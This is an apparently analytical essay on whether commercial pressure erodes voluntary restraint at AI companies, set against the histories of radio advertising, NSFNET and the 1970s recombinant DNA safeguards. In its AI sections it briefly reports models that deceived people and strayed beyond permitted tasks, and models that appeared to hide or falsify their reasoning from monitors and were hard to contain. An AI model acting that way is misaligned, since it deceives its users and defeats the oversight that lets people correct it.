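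Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with internet access blocked and tighter security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If those dates are right, the public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened. A pause does little to persuade competitors to pause as well if outsiders cannot observe it while it is happening.

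OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of the four cases, because the company had a nearly finished product and a date for selling it. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI badly needed the revenue, and its sales then stopped growing for two months. Nobody has shown that the missing model was the cause, but an improved product in October would presumably have helped.

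Safety and business interests were close in this case. Companies that give work to an AI agent don't want it to deceive them or access other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI already faced a Senate investigation over Hugging Face. Releasing a model with known faults of the same kind would have invited lawsuits. Customers could also recognise the danger, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a risk that customers do not notice.

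These cases still show that a company under commercial pressure does not always release what it has. They are weaker evidence that restraint can last, because each delay ended when the company decided that it had fixed the problem, and none was long enough for the company to lose its place at the frontier. A competitor three months behind would have made up at most about a quarter of the gap during OpenAI's two training pauses, and less in practice, because much of OpenAI's other work continued.

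### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of pausing frontier development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake (Quartz, 2026). But Anthropic did not offer to stop first. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its condition that a meaningful pause "would require multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The labs would also have to prove to one another that they had slowed.

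In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down", and that there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree. His second objection is stronger than his first. Anthropic's position is coherent if it sincerely prefers a joint pause to a race, and a race to pausing alone. But a company that never intended to pause could take the same position without giving anything up, if it was confident that somebody would refuse.

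Support grew among employees of the leading laboratories, more than 1,200 of whom signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in late July. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. It is much easier to agree on having the ability to slow down than on a date for doing so.

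On 12 September, soon after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei and Altman both said that development should slow. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic made a unilateral commitment about outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman had written in August that OpenAI would act alone on safety standards until the whole field could coordinate. But Amodei wanted the government to grant an antitrust waiver for an agreement about pace. An American waiver would not resolve the antitrust question in Europe, where the companies had nobody to ask for one.

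The legal worry was reasonable. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to release new products more slowly looks a lot like one. The law allows each company to slow down on its own, even if it expects the others to follow. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

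Whatever its merits, the suit makes cooperation harder. Askell and colleagues thought cooperation needs trust, and public promises are the obvious way for rivals to build it. If those promises can also be used as evidence of a conspiracy, lawyers will advise executives to say less. OpenAI representatives nevertheless told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough if the companies only want to exchange safety information.

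Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to sell shares. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports analysts' view that the companies were seeking public favour and trying to shape the rules that would govern them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from existing harms, such as military uses of AI. Her criticism is fair, but a company hoping to sell shares has obvious reasons not to announce that it may slow down. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the pledges had unsettled some businesses that buy the companies' models.

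The government did not want a slowdown either. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. The companies were therefore asking for common rules from a government that had declined to enforce them, which made their conditional promises easy to keep. The government's position also makes it harder to blame only the companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely wanted binding rules for everyone, they lacked the political support to get them, and commercial pressure was only one of the reasons.

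### Models that nobody outside can use

By November some employees wanted to go further than their chief executives. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Parekh summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The most advanced models had become very hard to contain in tests, and some appeared to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or give a false version of it. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, others wanted to stop training new ones, and a few feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

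People who talk to journalists about such worries are probably more worried than their colleagues, so "many" could mean a small minority. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The company also said that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe.

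A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales, but it can still use the model to design the next one, and so may gain on its competitors while appearing to hold back. According to a figure in Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. Restricting Mythos to selected customers therefore did little to slow Anthropic's own research, whereas OpenAI's pauses in training directly slowed at least part of its research.

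OpenAI proposed a limit on capability itself on 30 November. Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when a developer has shown adequate safeguards. To measure it they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, then

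perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

A model that gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, because their product is 1/16 and the square root of 16 is 4. Its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and an agreement would set a score that no model may go below until its developer has met the safety conditions.

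Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Developers could therefore obey the limit and still build more dangerous systems.

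Kaplan's objections seem correct, but they apply to the proposed measure, not to the proposal itself. Publishing the figures was also more useful than another statement of concern, because companies cannot keep an agreement about capability unless each can see roughly where the others are. In five days, the two companies had moved from a general idea to an argument about measurement. Neither had named a level at which it would stop if the others refused. On the day Kaplan replied, the press reported that Brockman had made revenue OpenAI's guiding measure.

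## Radio and the internet: networks that began with little or no commerce

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worked in one industry for less than two decades, which is too narrow a basis for judging whether companies usually give up restraint to make money. Radio is a good comparison because broadcasting reached the United States and Britain at almost the same time. In 1922 officials in both countries disliked the idea of radio advertising. By 1934 advertising paid for nearly all American radio, while the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) carried none. Companies in both countries wanted to make money from broadcasting, and the results differed mainly because their governments made different decisions about licences and funding.

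### Who would pay for American radio?

When the first American stations opened in 1920, nobody knew how to make money from broadcasting. Manufacturers ran stations to sell radio sets, other businesses to get publicity, and colleges to teach. By the end of 1921 there were 60 stations and 600,000 sets, according to the Hoover Presidential Library's *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (2026).

Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called a conference on radio in February 1922. By his own account, reprinted in American Heritage's *radio gets policeman*, he told it that nobody should let such a useful service be "drowned in advertising chatter". The magazine Radio Broadcast (1922) reported that the conference also heard about the "undesirability of ether advertising". But Hoover had no clear legal power to forbid advertising and, according to *Don't Touch That Dial!* (MacDonald, 1978), believed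 government should leave industry to run itself.

Six months later the telephone company AT&T began selling time on its New York station, WEAF. It called this toll broadcasting, because anyone could pay to use the station as they would a telephone. On 28 August a property company bought ten minutes to promote its flats, for $50 according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Making Radio Pay* (2024) or $100 according to MacDonald. Few businesses followed at first. Yellowstone Public Radio (2012) puts WEAF's total sales by October at $550.

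People proposed many other ways to pay for programmes, including subscriptions, donations, a 2% tax on manufacturers, and scrambled broadcasts that listeners would pay to decode. David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading radio company, opposed advertising until about 1925. Stations badly needed income. Between 1922 and 1925, by MacDonald's count, 1,079 opened and 626 closed.

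Radio came to depend on advertising partly because of a technical decision. Smulyan (1994), in *Selling Radio*, explains that listeners wanted national programmes. Broadcasters could have supplied these with very powerful transmitters or shortwave relays, but they chose to link local stations by rented telephone lines, and the rent was so high that they needed a large new source of income. Even then, the radio networks had to run a long campaign to persuade businesses that radio advertising worked. OpenAI's decision to rely on ever more computing power similarly left it needing a large new source of income.

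RCA launched the first national network, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), in 1926. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, notes that NBC presented itself as a public service that would sell only enough advertising to pay for good noncommercial programmes. According to American Heritage's *How the novelty item of 1920 became the world-straddling colossus of 1940*, its rival CBS, founded a year later, had no patents and sold no radio sets, so advertising was its only income. RCA had other income and could in principle have been more restrained, but it was under no obligation to be.

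### How regulators divided the air

In 1926 a federal judge ruled that Hoover's department had no authority to license stations as it had been doing. About 200 new broadcasters started up, and many used frequencies that others were already using. Congress hurriedly passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to reduce the number of stations. The commission was to favour applicants who best served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but Congress hardly discussed whether that meant commercial or nonprofit stations.

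The commission settled the matter in August 1928, when it moved almost every station to a new frequency. It reserved 40 of the 90 channels for one powerful station each and left about 600 other stations to share the remaining 50. Every three months, anyone could challenge a station's right to its frequency. The commission usually made the two sides share the frequency and gave most of the airtime to the one it considered more deserving.

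The commission generally preferred commercial stations. It reasoned that a company seeking profit would broadcast whatever the public wanted, whereas a college, church or trade union mainly wanted to spread its own views. It called these groups "propaganda" stations, though it said it did not mean the word as an insult. One was WLWL, which a Catholic order ran in New York. Campbell, in *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, a review of McChesney's later book on the subject, reports that by 1929 WLWL had less than 16 hours of airtime a week, none in the evening, while the commercial station on the same frequency had 110 hours.

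Educational stations declined as the networks grew:

| Year | College and university stations | Network stations as a share of all stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 128 | No national networks yet |
| 1927 | 95 | 6.4% |
| 1930–31 | Fewer than 50 | 30% |

The networks' share was larger than the figure in the last column, because their stations were more powerful and broadcast for longer. McChesney takes both into account and puts the share at nearly 70% by 1931. By 1934 nonprofit stations of all kinds had 2% of American broadcasting time.

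The number of college stations was already falling by about 14% a year between 1925 and 1927, before the commission had done anything, and it fell by at least 19% a year over the next three years. Many colleges evidently could not afford their stations, and the new rules made matters worse. A station with few listeners and no evening hours found it harder to raise money, and the commission then treated its lack of money as a reason to give it even less airtime.

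The commission said in its defence that many educators had given up voluntarily. In figures reprinted by Education by Radio, a reformers' newsletter, it counted 95 educational institutions that had held licences at some point since 1927. Only 44 were still broadcasting at the start of 1932, but 23 had voluntarily transferred their licences. Pressure from the commission could lie behind such a decision. Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 3* quotes an official at the University of Arkansas's station, who complained that the commission "cuts off our head, our arms and our legs" and then lets a station die naturally.

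Reformers asked Congress to reserve first 15% and later 25% of channels for nonprofit stations. But some educators wanted their own stations, while others, backed by NBC and the Carnegie Corporation, preferred free time on commercial ones. Leach (1983), in *Tuning Out Education*, argues that this hope of cooperating with commercial broadcasters was a major cause of the educators' defeat. Free airtime appealed to universities with no money in the Depression, but it let the networks decide what went on the air and when.

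The last serious attempt was an amendment by Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield, which would have reserved 25% of channels. Before the vote, NBC agreed to let Chicago's labour station have a frequency to itself, and the station's head stopped lobbying. CBS offered WLWL five more hours a day if it dropped its support for the amendment, but the priests refused. Politicians also had reason to stay on good terms with the networks, which gave them free airtime. In May 1934 the Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23. It would have passed if ten senators had switched sides, but it would still have needed the support of the House and President Roosevelt.

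### Britain's public corporation

British radio also began with manufacturers who wanted to sell sets. In October 1922, with the Post Office's encouragement, they formed the British Broadcasting Company. It could pay its shareholders a dividend of at most 7.5% a year, a much tighter limit than OpenAI's profit cap. It needed the Post Office's consent to take money for broadcasts. Its income came from royalties on the sale of sets and a share of the ten-shilling licence fee that each listening household had to pay.

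Two official committees then considered what should replace this arrangement. In 1923 the Sykes Committee advised against relying on advertising and argued that the state should keep ultimate control of broadcasting because it could influence public opinion so strongly. In 1926 the Crawford Committee recommended a public corporation that would act as a trustee for the national interest. The government agreed, and on 1 January 1927 the BBC began work under a royal charter, with the government choosing its governors. The manufacturers got their capital back and had little reason to fight the change, since good programmes would still sell radio sets whoever owned the stations.

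The licence fee solved the problem that had closed so many American stations. By 1927 more than two million households held licences at ten shillings each, which raised over £1 million a year, although the government kept part of it. The BBC's income grew with its audience, as an American network's did, but the BBC did not have to please advertisers or attract investors. It also had a legal monopoly, so no British competitor could take its listeners.

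Commercial pressure continued. *The Mythology of Commercial Broadcasting and the Contemporary Crisis of Public Broadcasting* (1997), a Graham Spry Fund lecture by McChesney, describes how advertisers tried in the early 1930s to make the BBC accept commercials and found almost no public support. They turned instead to stations in France and Luxembourg, which broadcast sponsored programmes in English and drew large British audiences on Sundays, when the BBC's programmes were especially solemn.

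Parliament ended the BBC's television monopoly in 1954, and commercial television began in September 1955. Britain's general refusal of broadcast advertising had lasted about 33 years. Even then, Parliament put the new service under a public authority and barred advertisers from sponsoring programmes as they did in America. The BBC kept its licence fee and, after more than 70 years of competition with commercial television, still carries no advertising on its services in Britain.

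### Did America have a choice?

McChesney argues that American commercial radio resulted from a political decision in which the public had little part. Three commissioners with close ties to the industry drew up the 1928 plan in unpublicised meetings with commercial broadcasters and engineers, many of whom worked for those broadcasters. Smulyan agrees that "nothing about the process was inevitable". Both point out that many listeners disliked advertising and that the industry feared a revolt.

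MacDonald reached the opposite conclusion, calling commercial radio in America "inevitable". He gave three reasons: businesses disliked government interference, donations could not support the stations, and the stations had to find revenue somewhere. The last two are strong, but they also applied in Britain, where the licence fee provided the money. His argument therefore depends on the first, which is about American politics. He shows at most that radio was bound to become commercial in a country that had already ruled out public funding.

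Some historians accept that politics decided the matter but think the politics were inevitable. Berkman's *The Not Quite So Inevitable Origins of Commercial Broadcasting in America* summarises their view, which its title disputes. They hold that a business-minded America was certain to choose advertising, and that Britain, whose ruling class felt a duty to educate the public, was certain to choose the BBC. Even if they are right, this does not support the claim that commercial incentives make the loss of restraint inevitable, because similar incentives led to opposite results in the two countries.

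Canada also fits this account poorly. Its radio developed much as America's did, with private stations and little planning, and by the late 1920s the American networks had affiliates in Toronto and Montreal. But a royal commission studied several countries' systems and recommended a public one, and Parliament voted for it in 1932. Canadians' fear that American companies would otherwise control their radio helped campaigners for the public system win support, including from business. Without such a threat, American reformers never won the same support from business.

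Campbell thinks the American reformers were "doomed from the outset", because RCA and its partners had pooled their radio patents between 1919 and 1921. The pool did give large companies a head start. But the American government had approved it, partly to end foreign control of radio, so the outcome still depended on a political choice, made a few years earlier.

Judging by Britain and Canada, McChesney is right that the United States could have chosen differently. But the choice became much harder with time. Advertisers hardly used national radio before 1928, but by 1934 they were spending $72 million a year on it. Regulators reserved some FM radio frequencies for educational stations in 1938 and some television channels in 1952, but by then, as Smulyan notes, commercial stations had the best frequencies and far more money.

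McChesney was less hopeful about the long run. He said in the same lecture that wherever public service principles dominate broadcasting, "they eventually succumb" to commercial pressure. Canada's history supports this, since commercial broadcasters there gradually regained the lead. Britain's supports it only in part, because commercial channels took much of the audience but did not turn the BBC into a business that depends on advertising.

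### The end of the ban on commercial traffic

For almost a decade, the internet's central network was publicly owned. The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, opened this network, NSFNET, in 1986 to connect universities with supercomputers. It served as a backbone, carrying traffic between smaller networks. Universities used it free of charge, and its rules barred ordinary commercial traffic. Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* describes how NSFNET grew from six centres in 1986 to 16 hubs in 1991, with connections about 800 times as fast.

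The Foundation loosened the ban in small steps. According to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, an exchange on a mailing list about internet history, the draft policy of 1988 required every use to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". A version from June 1990 broadened this to supporting research and education at academic institutions. This small change in wording let service providers sign up customers without asking each one for a scholarly purpose. In March 1991 the Foundation also admitted the research arms of companies taking part in open scholarly work, according to Living Internet's *NSFNET*. There is no agreed date for the end of the ban. Curran (2015), writing on the same mailing list, recalled significant changes in both 1991 and 1992. In 1992 Congress allowed the Foundation to support networks that carried other traffic if this would make them more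 useful for research and education.

Meanwhile the organisations running the backbone had found a way to sell access to it. Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) recounts that a new nonprofit called ANS took over much of the work in September 1990. Merit, a group of Michigan universities, had set up ANS with IBM and the telephone company MCI. ANS soon created a for-profit subsidiary to serve businesses, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2019. Competitors complained that ANS was profiting from a taxpayer-funded network. In 1991 several of them built their own exchange so that business traffic could avoid NSFNET, though according to Fast Company Middle East the exchange could not match NSFNET's connections.

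The Foundation asked for bids in 1993 for a new design in which private carriers would do the backbone's work, and it shut NSFNET down on 30 April 1995. It left the carriers to decide how to connect with each other. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* traces the lack of American regulation of these connections to that decision.

Commercial demand clearly helped to end the ban, but the ban existed because the government was paying for a research network, not to protect the public. Few people thought business email was dangerous. The Foundation wanted the internet to grow and did not want to keep paying for everybody's traffic. It could still have demanded more in return, such as an obligation on the large carriers to connect with small ones on fair terms. The growth of commercial networks explains why the Foundation withdrew when it did, but not why it attached so few conditions.

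### Standards, the web and Wikipedia

The cables are privately owned, but many of the technical rules that let computers communicate over them are free for anyone to read and use. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body whose participants mostly work for companies, writes these rules. This arrangement has survived enormous commercial growth largely because it suits the companies, which would lose customers if their equipment could not communicate with everybody else's.

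The web stayed free because of a deliberate decision. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund. On 30 April 1993 CERN put the web's basic software in the public domain, giving up its right to charge for it. A few weeks earlier the University of Minnesota had announced fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular, and developers began to abandon Gopher. A later CERN director who wanted revenue would have found the decision very hard to reverse, because anyone was free to copy the software, whereas OpenAI could remove its profit cap by negotiating with the people involved. Companies went on to make fortunes from websites and browsers without having to buy permission from an owner of the web.

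Wikipedia is the best example of a large website that has refused advertising. It began in 2001 as a project of Bomis, a small company that made its money from advertising. When contributors heard in early 2002 that Wikipedia might carry advertisements too, many Spanish-language contributors left and started a separate encyclopedia with copies of the articles, which the free licence allowed. Jimmy Wales, who ran Bomis, ruled out advertising, and in 2003 he handed Wikipedia to a new nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation.

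Like OpenAI's staff in November 2023, the Spanish contributors had power because the project depended on them and they could leave together. But they owned no shares, so a more profitable Wikipedia would not have made them richer, and they used their power to defend the restraint. Wikipedia is also cheap to run for its size, because volunteers write it. The Foundation has since started selling large companies faster access to its data, but most of its income still comes from donations.

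### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The most obvious difference is cost. The Wikimedia Foundation raised about $180 million in the year to June 2024. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 would fund the foundation at that rate for more than 600 years. Ten shillings a household could fund the BBC because a national radio service was affordable, whereas a public budget for a frontier laboratory would have to keep growing.

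Governments also had a simple way to control radio. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so somebody had to decide who could broadcast, and the British government used that power to create a monopoly. AI developers do not need a frequency. Because they sell worldwide, a restrained national laboratory would also be harder to protect from foreign competitors than the BBC was, and even the BBC lost listeners to Radio Luxembourg.

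Governments imposed most of the important limits on radio and NSFNET, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly set their own and could change them when they became expensive to keep. The BBC's long refusal of advertising is therefore good evidence that a legal restraint with reliable funding can last, but much weaker evidence about voluntary promises.

The harms also differ. The limits on advertising and commercial traffic, unlike biologists' later safeguards on gene splicing, were not meant to prevent a dangerous accident. A listener who preferred the BBC could enjoy it whatever the commercial stations did, so one restrained broadcaster was worth having. But one careful AI laboratory does much less good if a careless competitor releases a model that can help make a biological weapon.

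This difference reverses the lesson of CERN's decision. CERN prevented any company from controlling the web by giving it away, and there was little reason to fear what strangers might do with a way of linking documents. A laboratory that gave away a dangerous model would also prevent any one company from controlling it, but nobody could then stop people from removing its safeguards.

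## Genetic engineering: the 1975 safeguards and the race for the human genome

Biologists set the first limits on genetic engineering themselves in 1974, whereas governments limited radio advertising and commercial internet traffic. The biologists feared an accident, and no company was yet selling anything made with the technique. That makes them the closest precedent for the founders of the AI companies. Between 1978 and 1982, American officials relaxed most of the resulting rules while an industry grew around the technique. Scientists who had helped write the rules said the danger had turned out to be small, while critics said officials had given in to business. The scientists have the better case on the danger, but commercial pressure probably hastened the change.

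### A pause for two kinds of experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Researchers usually put it into a bacterium, often E. coli, which copies the new genes whenever it divides. In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that a scientist who heard of the plan telephoned Berg to object that E. coli lives in the human gut. Berg's laboratory gave up the experiment.

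By 1974 the technique had become much easier. That July, in a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven researchers conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The letter had no legal force, but every scientist complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

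Complying meant giving up fairly little, since the pause lasted seven months and most of the field could carry on. But some of the people who called for restraint already had a commercial interest to protect, though the letter gave little sign of it. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had worked out a practical way to copy genes in bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Cohen described the invention to Stanford's licensing office a month before the letter appeared. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the pause. Stanford's biochemists worried about how this would look when they were advising everyone else to "go slow". The application broke no rule, and Cohen said he would not gain from it personally.

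In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, asked them not to discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might treat a laboratory after an accident, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might write the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, thought this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they voted to restart most experiments with precautions matched to the suspected danger. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

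### What the guidelines required, and of whom

NIH, the government agency that pays for most American medical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines in June 1976. They combined two kinds of barrier, which Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out in detail. Physical barriers kept bacteria inside the laboratory, and biological barriers meant that those that escaped would probably die:

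| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and rooms at low air pressure |
| P4 | An isolated building or suite designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | The common laboratory strain, E. coli K-12, which does not normally settle in the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened version, with laboratory tests showing that at most one in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside |
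| EK3 | An EK2 version that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Each permitted experiment needed a level of both physical and biological containment. At EK2, one of the biological levels, if an accident released a billion bacteria, no more than about ten should survive with their new DNA.

The guidelines banned some experiments, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous microbes or genes for very powerful toxins, and any deliberate release into the environment. For DNA known to make harmful products, they also limited cultures to ten litres unless NIH's advisory committee made an exception. The guidelines provided for later relaxation. Containment would start high, because the dangers were guesswork, and would be lowered only when "substantial relevant information" justified it.

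At first the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH grants. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded, but a company using its own money could legally ignore them. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills to close the gap. Two got through committee, but neither house voted on any of them. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to report their work also failed. Many scientists had opposed legislation, with Cohen heavily involved, and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, count its defeat among the benefits of having acted early. Self-restraint was partly a way to avoid legislation, and it left companies without binding rules just as they were starting up.

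In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed a hearing on Harvard's plans, where one protest sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months and then made the NIH rules binding throughout the city. The binding rules evidently did not drive biotechnology companies away, since Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

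The protests were unpleasant for the scientists who had raised the alarm. According to Distillations, Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would do if he "had to do it over again".

### The race to make insulin

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. They wanted to use bacteria to make human insulin, because diabetics then had to rely on insulin from pigs and cattle. Two academic groups were also pursuing the insulin gene, one at Harvard and one at UCSF, where Boyer worked.

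Early in 1977 a UCSF researcher used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had approved but not yet certified. The university's scientists discovered the mistake on 4 February, but Yi found that they kept working with the results into March before eventually destroying them. The breach was small, because nothing suggests the carrier was dangerous, but it shows how researchers in a race treated a rule that slowed them down. A visitor who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

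Genentech won the race to make human insulin while staying within the rules. Taking the insulin gene from human cells required a P4 laboratory, because natural DNA might carry unknown viruses. Boyer did not want to work in one, so he hired chemists to build the gene from scratch. The strictest rules did not apply to artificial DNA. It carried no hidden viruses, so the method also removed the danger that had worried NIH. The chemist Arthur Riggs later recalled that the controversy had "influenced a change in the plan". By September 1978 Genentech had its insulin, ahead of both rivals, and Eli Lilly, a large drug company, signed a contract to develop it. A company can be cautious and still win a race, especially when the rules leave it free to find a safer method.

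NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages, as the industry grew:

| Date | Safeguards | Business |
|---|---|---|
| July–November 1974 | Scientists call for the pause | Stanford applies for the Cohen–Boyer patent |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting | |
| April–June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | Boyer and Swanson found Genentech |
| September 1978 | | Genentech makes human insulin in bacteria |
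| December 1978 | First general relaxation | |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with E. coli K-12; local committees take over much of the notification | |
| June 1980 | | In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court allows patents on engineered organisms, by five votes to four |
| October 1980 | | Genentech sells shares to the public |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other experiments, with less reporting | |
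| December 1980 | | The Patent Office grants the Cohen–Boyer patent |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts most work with E. coli K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies | |
| April 1982 | NIH revises the rules again, but keeps them mandatory for institutions it funds | |

Genentech offered its shares at $35, and within an hour they reached $88, although no patient could yet buy its insulin. The Cohen–Boyer patent, which Stanford licensed to hundreds of companies, earned the two universities about $255 million before it expired in 1997. Cohen had told critics in 1976 that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence. This requirement might have closed the gap in the rules, but Yi sees little evidence that it restrained anyone during the race for insulin, which ended before the patent was granted.

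### Did the evidence change, or the interests?

Berg and Singer say the rules were relaxed because scientists learned more about the modified organisms. By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. That record is strong evidence that relaxing the rules was safe, but officials in 1978 did not have it, so it cannot explain their decision.

Some evidence supported relaxing the safeguards. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, which made it much less likely that a stray animal gene would work in a bacterium. NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting the genes of a mouse virus into weakened E. coli and giving the bacteria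 to mice, which did not become infected. Critics replied that some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, so the test had not excluded every danger. NIH published these results in March 1979, after the first relaxation of the safeguards but before the later ones.

The historian Susan Wright rejects this account. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright uses archives and interviews from the United States and Britain to trace the struggle over the rules. In an essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright argues that "the exertion of social interests" decided the rules, rather than answers to the technical questions. Those interests included drug companies, new biotechnology firms, governments and the scientists themselves. Among other documents, Wright cites records of a meeting between the NIH director and private industry three weeks before the guidelines came out,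 and another between health officials and drug manufacturers ten weeks before the first relaxation took effect. The meetings show that companies had access to officials, but not that they changed the officials' views.

Britain offers a better test. Trade unions had seats on its advisory committee, and until 1978 its policy differed from America's. Worries about foreign competition then outweighed the unions' reservations, and the two countries' rules became similar again. Wright's theory predicts this, but so does the rival theory, because scientists in both countries were reading the same studies. American politicians talked openly about foreign competition. The National Academies quote Senator Albert Gore warning of "serious competition from other nations" in biotechnology, but Gore only entered the Senate in 1985, when NIH had already done most of the relaxing.

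Genentech's share sale and the Supreme Court's ruling cannot have caused the first two relaxations of the rules, because they came later. The race for insulin could have, but academics without a company also wanted easier rules, because few of them could get into a P4 laboratory and they too were competing to publish first. Neutral witnesses are hard to find, since Berg helped to found a biotechnology company in 1980 and NIH both regulated the research and paid for it.

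On balance, the scientific evidence explains the relaxation of the guidelines better than commercial pressure does, though business may well have influenced the timing. The guidelines provided for restrictions to be loosened as knowledge grew, and what researchers learned did support loosening them. The 1981 exemption is easier to defend than the 1978 revision, which came before the mouse results. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause while it still found the evidence of danger ambiguous.

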